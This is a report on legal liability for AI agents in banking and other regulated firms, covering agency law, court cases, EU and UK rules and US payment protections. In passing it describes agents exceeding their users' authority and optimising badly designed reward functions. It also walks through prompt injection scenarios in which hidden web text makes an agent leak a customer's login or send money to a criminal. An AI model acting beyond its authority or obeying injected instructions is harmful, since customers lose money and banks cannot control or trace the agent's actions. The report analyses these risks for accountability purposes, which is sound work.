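# Governing networks of AI agents in regulated industries: accountability, audit trails and reporting duties

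## AI agents at work in regulated firms

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as calling tools or sending instructions, towards a goal set by a person or another program. Banks, brokers, insurers and hospitals are using agents for tasks that carry legal duties, such as fraud checks and loan applications. Some of these agents pass parts of a task to other agents, including some that belong to suppliers or customers. These handovers make it harder to establish who authorised a step, where a mistake began and who has to correct it.

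Older automation in these firms mostly consists of models that do one thing. A credit-scoring model takes in a fixed set of facts about an applicant (income, debts, repayment history) and returns a number, and a member of staff or a simple rule acts on it. The model cannot request a missing payslip or write a letter. Because its task and type of input stay the same, a bank can test it by running old applications through it and comparing the scores with how the borrowers later repaid.

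An AI agent is usually built around a language model with access to tools such as a database search, a payment system or an email account. The model reads the goal and the available information, chooses a step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats the process until it treats the task as finished. Generative AI on its own only produces text, code or images from a prompt, while agentic AI can also plan, make decisions and execute tasks (Reuters, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Because nobody has to specify the order of the steps in advance, agents are useful for work that doesn't follow a set procedure. But a bank learns less from testing an agent on last year's cases than from testing a scoring model on them, since the agent may take a different route next time.

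Agents can also call other agents. Suppose a driver sends an insurer a claim for a dented door. One agent, the orchestrator, assigns one sub-agent to check what the policy covers and another to estimate the repair cost from photographs, then combines their results and sends a payment instruction. Each sub-agent typically has access only to what the orchestrator sent it, and may pass part of its work to another agent. An agent network is two or more agents whose combined work produces an outcome, whether one firm runs them all or several do.

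An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, in this case the insurer. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to do a task, and either a principal or another agent can delegate. The delegation chain is the series of delegations that links the final payment back to the insurer.

### What makes a firm regulated

A regulated firm needs a licence or approval to operate and answers to a supervisor, which can inspect it, fine it or take the licence away. Most US brokers, for example, answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025) sets out brokers' duties. A broker must run a supervisory system suited to its business, keep prescribed records, and have procedures for notifying customers if someone has probably accessed their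 sensitive data without permission. Some duties fall on particular people. For example, senior management must approve the firm's anti-money-laundering programme in writing.

Hospitals have duties over patients' records similar to those brokers have over trading records. In both industries, these duties still apply when software takes over the work. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they would to any other tool. When an agent makes a mistake, any company may face an unhappy customer and perhaps a lawsuit, but a regulated firm may also have to give its regulator the records and report what happened by a deadline.

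### FINRA's list of agent types and risks

On 27 January 2026, a date that Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) records, FINRA published what its staff had learned from talking to member firms about agents. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, the post that carries these observations, sorts the agents into six types:

- conversational agents, which work out from text or speech what a user wants and carry it out across several systems
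- software development agents, which write, test and debug code and manage the infrastructure it runs on
- fraud detection and prevention agents, which run routine fraud checks and escalate suspicious cases faster
- trade and anti-money-laundering surveillance agents, which monitor alerts and trading for signs of manipulation, insider dealing and other banned practices
- process automation and optimisation agents, which run business workflows, decide within set limits and coordinate actions across systems
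- trade execution agents, which analyse markets, generate strategies and place trades

FINRA offers these types as a vocabulary. It gives no figures for them, describes them as things the industry is beginning to explore, and states that its post creates no new requirements. The last type in particular shouldn't be read as normal practice. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Financial Times reporting, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

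The post also repeats seven risks from the December 2025 oversight report. An agent may act without a human having checked and approved the action. It may also go beyond what its user allowed or intended. A long series of reasoning steps can make an outcome hard to trace or explain. Agents that handle sensitive data may store, disclose or misuse it. A general-purpose agent may not know enough about the industry to do a specialised task consistently. A badly designed reward function (the score an AI system is trained to increase) may lead the agent to optimise for something that hurts investors or markets. Finally, agents have the familiar problems of generative AI, which FINRA lists as bias, privacy and hallucination (false output presented as fact).

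The list is sensible, but every item describes one agent and its user. It doesn't cover an agent that works as intended but acts on a wrong answer from another firm's agent. The oversight report comes closer to that problem in its separate advice on vendors, which suggests that brokers assess how their vendors use generative AI and consider the risk from "fourth-party vendors" (the vendors' own suppliers) that handle the brokers' data.

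### How many firms run agents

The best current figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a joint survey published on 26 October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

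What the agents may do matters more than the headline. The same firms described how much freedom they give them, and a firm could give more than one answer:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

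Agents for office productivity and coding were the most common. Only 16% of the firms used agents for automated communication with customers. At most 9% used them for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. The firms reported on themselves, and the two regulators present the results as evidence about those that took part, so the 80% may well be too high for the industry as a whole. Still, firms have more reason to be careful when describing their progress with AI to their own supervisor than to a journalist or a consultant.

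Results differ widely between surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomous". If the term includes agents that execute actions within fixed rules, the British figure is at least 46%, which is much closer to 58%.

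Firms also use the word "agent" loosely. Ruppert's definition requires software that completes tasks without human intervention and without predefined rules, and much of what UK firms reported would not meet it. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption for this reason, and because banks lack a way to measure the return.

Official EU surveys are less helpful because they don't report on agents separately. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) found that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, but it counted the two together. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries in its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, but most of these insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

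For the rest of the world, a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of financial firms were "experimenting" with agentic AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). Such experiments may never reach customers. KPMG (2026) puts deployment at US banks at 39%, based on a poll of 204 leaders of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue.

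None of these figures describes hospitals, and there is no good reason to carry a bank's percentage over to a ward.

Dependence on suppliers is easier to establish. In the British survey, third parties provided 39% of all the AI systems firms reported, and 53% of those firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. According to 凤凰网's account of the survey, only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A bank may therefore know very little about an agent it rents, even if it knows its own well.

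### The refused loan

A bank might use AI agents to handle loan applications. Its intake agent receives an application and acts as orchestrator. It delegates verifying the applicant's income to an agent that a supplier runs, and sends it a payslip. The supplier's agent returns a figure for annual income, which the intake agent passes to the bank's credit agent. The credit agent applies the lending policy and refuses the loan. A fourth agent writes to the applicant.

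The refusal is a mistake. The bank requires an income of 35,000 for a loan of this size, and the payslip shows pay of 2,000 every two weeks, or 52,000 a year. The supplier's agent takes it for a monthly payslip and reports an income of 24,000.

Three of the four agents have done what the bank set them to do. The credit agent receives only an income figure labelled "verified", not the payslip, and applies the policy to it correctly. The letter gives low income as the reason, which matches the bank's file but is false. Ruppert remarks that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, and a loan officer who had handled a few thousand payslips might have checked this one again. The application form may have stated the right income, but the discrepancy goes unnoticed unless someone at the bank thought to have an agent compare the two figures.

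Banks already use agents in lending, as in this example. Banking Dive reports that three in five banks surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini use agentic AI for loan processing and customer onboarding. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* lists loan underwriting among the areas where many banks are deploying autonomous agents. The example's use of a rented component is also ordinary. A refusal that no human reviews is unusual, at least in Britain, where few firms expect to let agents approve customer outcomes. But adding a loan officer at the end of the chain would not necessarily change the result if that officer saw the same 24,000 and the same label.

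The case raises three questions. The first is who is accountable for the refusal. The bank made the decision, the supplier made the error, a manager at the bank presumably approved the arrangement, and another company may have built the model inside the supplier's agent, so each can blame someone else.

The bank's own records may be complete and still not show the mistake. They may show only that a request went out, a verified figure came back, and the credit agent applied the policy. The misreading happened on the supplier's systems, so finding it depends on what records the supplier kept, whether the bank has a right to see them, and whether anything links the supplier's entry to this application.

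The last question is whom the bank must tell. The applicant has an interest in knowing the true reason for the refusal, and the supervisor may too. Banks seem unsure about reporting. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Reporting AI failures to regulators was chosen by 38%, and procedures for switching a model off by 34%. American Banker added the two figures and reported in its headline that 72% of banks lack these things. The survey doesn't support that claim, since a bank's weakest area might still be adequate. But a bank that is slow to report could leave more than one applicant uninformed, because the supplier presumably has other customers and its agent may have misread every two-weekly payslip they sent.

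## Who answers for an agent's acts: the firm, its managers and its suppliers

Nobody can sue an AI agent, fine it or take away its licence, because it is not a person in law. It cannot make a contract in its own name or appear in court. Unlike a company, which the law treats as a person, it has no property that a successful claimant could collect from and no directors whom a regulator could question. When an agent causes a loss, courts and regulators therefore look for the people and firms behind it.

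A claimant may argue that the agent's act binds the firm that used it, that somebody at the firm or its supplier was careless, or that the software was a defective product. A regulator does not need any of these arguments to act against a firm it licenses, because the firm keeps its duties whether a person or an agent does the work.

### Agency law, and where the comparison with a human agent fails

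In law, "agent" has long meant a person or company that acts for a principal. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay for the Stanford Law Review, takes the elements of this relationship from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American judge-made law. The principal shows that it wants the agent to act, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has the right to control the agent, and the agent agrees or simply does the work. The agent's acts within its authority then bind the principal.

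An agent's authority can come from what the principal tells the agent (actual authority) or leads outsiders to believe (apparent authority). Suppose a bank gives a man the title of loan officer but privately forbids him to approve loans over 10,000. If he approves a loan of 20,000, a customer who doesn't know about the limit can usually hold the bank to it. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent on a bank's website. Customers see the bank's logo but not the limits in the agent's settings, so the bank would struggle to disown a promise because the agent broke an internal rule. But the customer's belief must be reasonable, so someone who uses trick instructions to get a 0% mortgage offer from the agent has a poor case.

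Agency law also lets an agent appoint a sub-agent to do part of the work if the principal has expressly or implicitly agreed. The agent then answers to the principal for what the sub-agent does. In the loan example, the supplier could be the bank's legal agent, and a company that the supplier hires to read payslips could be its sub-agent. The bank could then hold the supplier to account for that company's mistakes, even if the bank has no contract with the company. The AI sub-agents inside the bank have no such legal status. The intake agent can't be liable to the bank for what the credit agent does, because both are the bank's tools.

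The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, and there are good reasons not to stretch the comparison with human agents. When a human employee is careless, the employer generally has to pay even if it hired, trained and supervised that employee well, because the law attributes the employee's negligence to the employer. Software can't be negligent, so a claimant has to show that people were careless, for example in how they chose, tested, limited or monitored the agent. If they all took reasonable care and the agent still misread a payslip, the claim may fail where the same claim about a human clerk would have succeeded. A human agent who exceeds their authority may also owe the outsider damages personally, whereas an AI agent has no assets from which to pay them.

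Chang worries more about control. A principal normally tells its agent what to do and checks the result, but a firm that rents an AI system often cannot inspect its decision rules. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if the principal seldom uses it, and that customers keep this right because they can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the outputs and override individual decisions. This argument is convincing for a large bank, but less so for a small insurer that has accepted a supplier's standard terms and has no right to audit the system.

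### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The most cited case on a firm's responsibility for its chatbot concerned C$812.02. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that the discount did not apply after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a refund, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

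In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation (Rivers, 2024). Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed the duty because of its commercial relationship with the customer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

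Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that a chatbot is still just part of the airline's website. Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's summary of the airline's position.

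The decision is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. An employee represented the airline, which didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. It also gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal never considered whether a supplier shared the blame. But the tribunal still found a lack of reasonable care, without any evidence of how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. If other courts are as ready to infer carelessness from a wrong answer, it will matter less in practice whether the error came from a careless clerk or faulty software.

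### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

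American employment law prohibits discrimination by an "employer", which it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a supplier can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes "delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". Under this theory, the legal agent is the supplier, Workday, which uses its software to do the delegated work.

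The theory has a limit, as Chang describes it. Liability follows the power to decide, so a company that sells a spreadsheet isn't liable when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over forty. Software that only recommends candidates falls in between, and Chang would look at whether recruiters really review the recommendations or almost always follow them. This seems the right test for lending too, where a loan officer may approve any figure labelled "verified". But Lin relied on the words "any agent" in employment statutes, so a court would not automatically apply her reasoning to a bank's supplier.

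Nobody has yet proved that Workday discriminated. Lin had to accept Mobley's allegations as true at that stage. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let those about discriminatory effects proceed. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

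The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse nationwide classes and break up the age group. The company calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions". It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that enabled the features as from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison is accurate, it could damage the case more than any argument about agency law. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

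### The defence that the AI acted by itself

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes.

California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, may change few results. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully. Its example of an attempt was *Moffatt*. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted version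 expressly allows evidence on all three.

A bank facing a claim in California therefore could not use as a defence that its credit agent acted on its own. It could still argue that the misreading was unforeseeable, or that most of the fault lay with the supplier. The applicant would have to prove the rest of the case as usual. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a narrower rule in Connecticut, where since 1 October 2026 employers have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

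### Defective software in the EU

Under product liability, a claimant need only show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, extends this rule to software, including AI systems.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 onwards. Older products stay under the old rules. The directive's original text covered products released after 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this in May to "after 8 December 2026".

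A directive also needs national law to put it into effect, and some countries are late. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria had only a draft, whose consultation closed on 12 November, and the government had not sent a bill to parliament by early December. Januschewsky adds that manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply security updates, as long as they control the software. This matters for AI agents because suppliers may change them every few weeks.

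The directive does little for people who lose money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. If a hospital's agent miscalculates a dose and injures a patient, the patient may have a claim against the agent's manufacturer, but the refused borrower has none because the loss is purely financial.

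### Outsourcing and the named manager

Financial supervisors start from the rule that a firm remains responsible for any task it outsources. Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm that hands an important function to a supplier remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act applies the same principle to the computing services that financial firms buy. Without this principle, a bank could shed its duties by paying an unlicensed company to carry them out.

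Britain also holds individuals responsible. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. When a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can take action against the manager in charge of that part of the business, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

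The bank remains responsible for the refused loan, but its head of lending may have done enough if they tested the supplier's agent on two-weekly payslips, set up checks on its output and acted on complaints. A head of lending who accepted the supplier's assurances without testing them is more likely to be held responsible. The regime gives a particular person a reason to ask awkward questions before the agent goes live, which a fine on the bank may not do.

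The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, applies these principles to AI agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether the firm builds a system or buys it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks the systems create and which controls they need, both in real time and under stress. Many will find this hard, since few firms in the British survey claimed to understand their suppliers' systems in depth. Firms must also meet the existing Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm.

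### When a technology provider needs authorisation

The FCA's statement also concerns companies that have never thought of themselves as financial firms. A business that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation, because Parliament sets the boundary and the test is what the agent does. Albu lists the activities that may need authorisation as payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, by moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. This is a useful rule of thumb but not quite the legal test, because some of the activities Albu lists involve no transaction.

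Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. The FCA intends to keep assessing them and to use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without permission. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, but has not set a date.

The supplier in the loan example reads a payslip that the bank sends it, which doesn't obviously fall under any of these headings. If it then offers a version that logs in to applicants' current accounts and looks for salary payments, that may be an authorised information service. If the agent begins to suggest other lenders to people the bank has refused, the supplier may be a credit broker. A bank would do well to require notice of such changes in its contract, because an ordinary software update could bring the supplier under one of these headings.

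### What the bank owes, and what it can recover

The bank in the example has no general duty to lend, and the applicant's case is harder than Moffatt's. Moffatt spent money because of what the chatbot said, whereas the applicant did not rely on the figure of 24,000 and probably never saw it.

In the EU and the UK, data protection law offers the applicant more. It requires the bank to keep accurate personal data, so the applicant can have the income figure corrected, and it provides compensation for damage caused by a breach. An applicant who borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate could claim the difference, though not every error is a breach. If the bank and the supplier are both responsible for the damage, the applicant can recover the whole amount from either, and whichever pays can then recover the other's share. The bank can avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible,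 so naming the supplier is not enough.

The contract between the bank and its supplier largely determines how they divide the loss. The bank will want an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover certain losses. Chang considers this the proper way to divide the cost once the law has placed liability on the firm with the power to decide, and notes that Workday already negotiates such terms with its customers. But the terms can easily leave the bank with little protection. If the supplier promises correct figures for 98% of documents, one misread payslip is not a breach. A cap on damages may limit the bank's recovery to a small part of the cost of reopening hundreds of applications. An indemnity also does not change what the bank owes to the applicant or to its own supervisor.

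The EU's AI Act divides duties differently, by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has another company develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the main duties fall as follows:

| Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
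|---|---|
| Manage risks and control the quality of training data | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Write the technical documentation | Check that the input data it controls are relevant |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Assess the system against the Act before release | Monitor the system in use |

A bank that builds its own credit agent is both provider and deployer. The supplier of an agent that reads payslips is probably neither under the high-risk rules, because it supplies only a component. The Act requires the bank and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. If the supplier markets its agent as a tool for judging creditworthiness, it becomes a provider with the full set of duties. A bank can also take on a provider's duties by accident, for instance by using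 a general office agent to score borrowers.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Once they apply, they will govern how firms build and use these systems, but a firm that complies with all of them can still owe an applicant money.

### Do long chains leave nobody responsible?

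Some critics of AI agents argue that a long delegation chain creates a responsibility gap, because no single firm in the chain has both the knowledge and the control on which legal liability usually depends. Others usually reply that the firm that deploys the agents always answers for them.

A gap in liability can arise even when only two firms are involved. Judge Lin put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer in which a supplier knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know that it does so. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know. The US District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that, unless the supplier is liable as an agent, it appears that nobody is liable for the intentional discrimination.

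The reply is correct about supervisors, because the FCA can hold the bank to its duties without knowing whose model misread the payslip. But it is too optimistic about the person harmed, whose private claim may fail for lack of fault or knowledge, or because the law doesn't cover that kind of loss. The refused applicant may receive only an apology and a fresh decision. The supplier is the only firm that can correct the mistake for all its customers, yet it may pay nothing if its contract is well drafted.

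The reply also depends on the assumption that one firm deployed the whole chain. That assumption is weaker when a customer brings their own agent, and a bank's terms may leave the customer to bear the losses that agent causes. It is also weaker when several firms' agents each comply with their rules but together produce a bad result.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants by letting courts order firms to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the harm. It later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and supply AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability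 rules* that the Parliament is divided over bringing such rules back. Access to the supplier's records could matter more to someone in the applicant's position than a new ground for suing, because without them the applicant may never learn that the payslip was misread.

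## Who bears the loss when a customer's own agent acts

Every agent in the loan example worked for the bank or its supplier. But a customer can have an agent too, such as a personal assistant that logs in to their bank account to pay bills or move savings to a better rate. The bank didn't choose this agent, usually has no contract with the company that runs it, and may not be able to tell it from the customer. In October and November 2026, several of the largest US banks blocked these agents or rewrote their terms so that the customer bears the loss, though federal law limits their ability to shift losses this way.

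### What the banks changed

Banks began by limiting agents' access to accounts. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that by mid-October Citi did not let outside agents log in to accounts or carry out transactions, though customers could still give some companies read-only access to their data. Bank of America was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments agents make, and it wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account. JPMorgan planned to block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready.

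In September, JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* allowed an agent to use the bank's systems if it identified itself, labelled its traffic and truthfully answered any question about whether it was human. The bank changed the terms for its digital services on 27 October. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that under the new terms, third parties may no longer log in with a customer's details, and that a customer who gives an outside AI access anyway accepts all the risks and losses.

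Citi (2026) added a section to its user agreement in November that cautions customers against using outside agents. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even when it conflicts with the customer's instructions. If the customer's login then leaks, Citi also treats anything others do with it as authorised and accepts no duty to investigate. These terms don't apply to agents Citi provides.

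Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that it may treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer and may block some agents. The agreement itself, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), is firmer and states that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Customers must withdraw an agent's authority in good time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. According to Colliander, a spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw this authority outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see it happen.

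Much of this extends an older rule about human delegates. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for a delegate's transactions, including ones the customer did not want. But a human delegate has a separate username and password that the bank can disable, while an agent that uses the customer's own login does not.

US supervisors have left the matter open. Officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when it goes wrong. The Federal Reserve declined to comment on its contacts with bank executives, according to Albu, though regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

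### When a payment counts as unauthorised

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the rule that implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

The definition has an exception that is important for agents. If the consumer gave someone else the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this to a relative or co-worker who takes more than the consumer allowed, so the consumer bears the whole loss.

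The wording fits AI agents badly because an agent is not a person. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received the login. Or it could treat the agent as the consumer's instrument, which would mean that the consumer started the transfer and the Act's protection does not apply. Both readings favour the bank, at least until the consumer withdraws the agent's authority. Colliander notes that no court or supervisor has yet decided whether an agent falls under the exception. Banks anticipated the problem. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, a paper from its autumn 2025 symposium, has a chapter on gaps in the existing law.

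The Act forbids any agreement that waives these rights, although a contract may give the consumer more protection. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation E, said in guidance that a bank therefore cannot rely on terms that remove protection from customers who share their login with a third party. So a clause that "deems" every act of an agent authorised works against a consumer only where the Act would lead to the same result without it.

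Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge that the law may override their terms. Citi makes an exception for applicable law in its sentence about an agent's errors and excesses, but not in its sentences on leaked logins and on investigation.

The UK's Payment Services Regulations and the EU's second Payment Services Directive start from consent. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they agreed with the bank, and a record that somebody used the right login is not necessarily enough to prove it. These rules also stop banks from giving consumers less protection by contract. If a payment is unauthorised, the consumer's position is roughly as follows:

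| | US | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on the consumer's loss | $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of finding out, otherwise up to $500 | £35 in the UK, €50 in the EU |
| When the consumer can lose more | They fail to report a transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, and later transfers follow | They acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |
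| How soon the bank must act | Investigate within 10 business days, or refund provisionally and take longer | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud |

In the United States, carelessness does not raise the limit on a customer's liability, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. In Britain, a bank could argue that a customer who gave a password to an unlicensed agent was grossly negligent.

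But European law also regulates outside companies that start payments. They need a licence, as the FCA reminded builders of agents in November. If a payment through a licensed company was unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. The US has no equivalent, which is a major reason its banks are writing their own rules.

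### A misreading, a trick and a withdrawn permission

Suppose a customer has already paid $2,000 of a builder's $2,400 invoice. They tell their agent to pay the invoice, and it sends the full $2,400. Under US law, the customer has to get the extra $2,000 back from the builder because they gave the agent the login, even though it exceeded its authority. The banks' new terms don't change this. A British customer could argue that they never consented to that amount, but not if they approved it on their phone, as banks often require.

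The customer might also claim against the company that runs the agent. In California, AB 316 would stop that company from using the AI's autonomy as a defense. The customer would still have to show carelessness or a breach of a contract that the company wrote.

Liability is harder to assign when someone deceives the agent. In a prompt injection attack, a criminal hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Suppose the hidden text makes the agent reveal the customer's login, and the criminal uses it to take $2,400. The criminal started that transfer, and the customer never gave them the login. The commentary on Regulation E treats access obtained by fraud as unauthorised, so the bank should have to refund all but $50 if the customer reports it promptly. Citi's clause on leaked logins would put the loss on the customer, but it probably can't be enforced against a consumer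 in this situation.

Now suppose the hidden text makes the agent send the $2,400 itself. The agent used a login the customer had given it, so the exception probably applies and the customer gets nothing from the bank. A lawyer could argue that the criminal started the transfer by using the agent. A rule is hard to defend if the refund depends on whether the criminal or the manipulated agent submitted the payment. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law, and cases like this one seem likely to do so.

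Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most consumers, up to £85,000, when a fraudster tricks them into sending a bank transfer. It is unclear whether this rule applies when the fraudster deceives the consumer's software rather than the consumer.

In the third case, the customer removes the agent's permission in its settings, but the agent has kept the login and pays another bill a month later. Under American law, the outcome depends on whether the customer told the bank. A customer who told only the agent's provider probably bears the loss. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer whom Colliander cites, asks what happens if a customer has done everything right and can prove it, but the agent carries on anyway. If doing everything right included notifying the bank, the Act should protect the customer, provided the court treats the agent's provider as the person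 who received the login. The answer is less certain if the court treats the agent as the customer's instrument, though it would be odd to hold that customers started a transfer they had told everyone to stop.

Wells Fargo's demand for evidence is also hard to reconcile with the Act, under which the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. A customer who has notified the bank should not also have to prove that they told the agent to stop. They would still be wise to keep a dated copy of the notice and change their password, since a new password may well stop the agent more reliably than the agent's own settings.

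Business customers have far less protection. Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts, and under state commercial law a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure can usually treat a payment order as the customer's. Faisal points out that Wells Fargo's definition of an agent is broad enough to include a scheduled bookkeeping script. A small firm that lets software pay its suppliers is therefore probably more exposed to losses than a consumer who uses a chatbot.

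### Who should bear the loss

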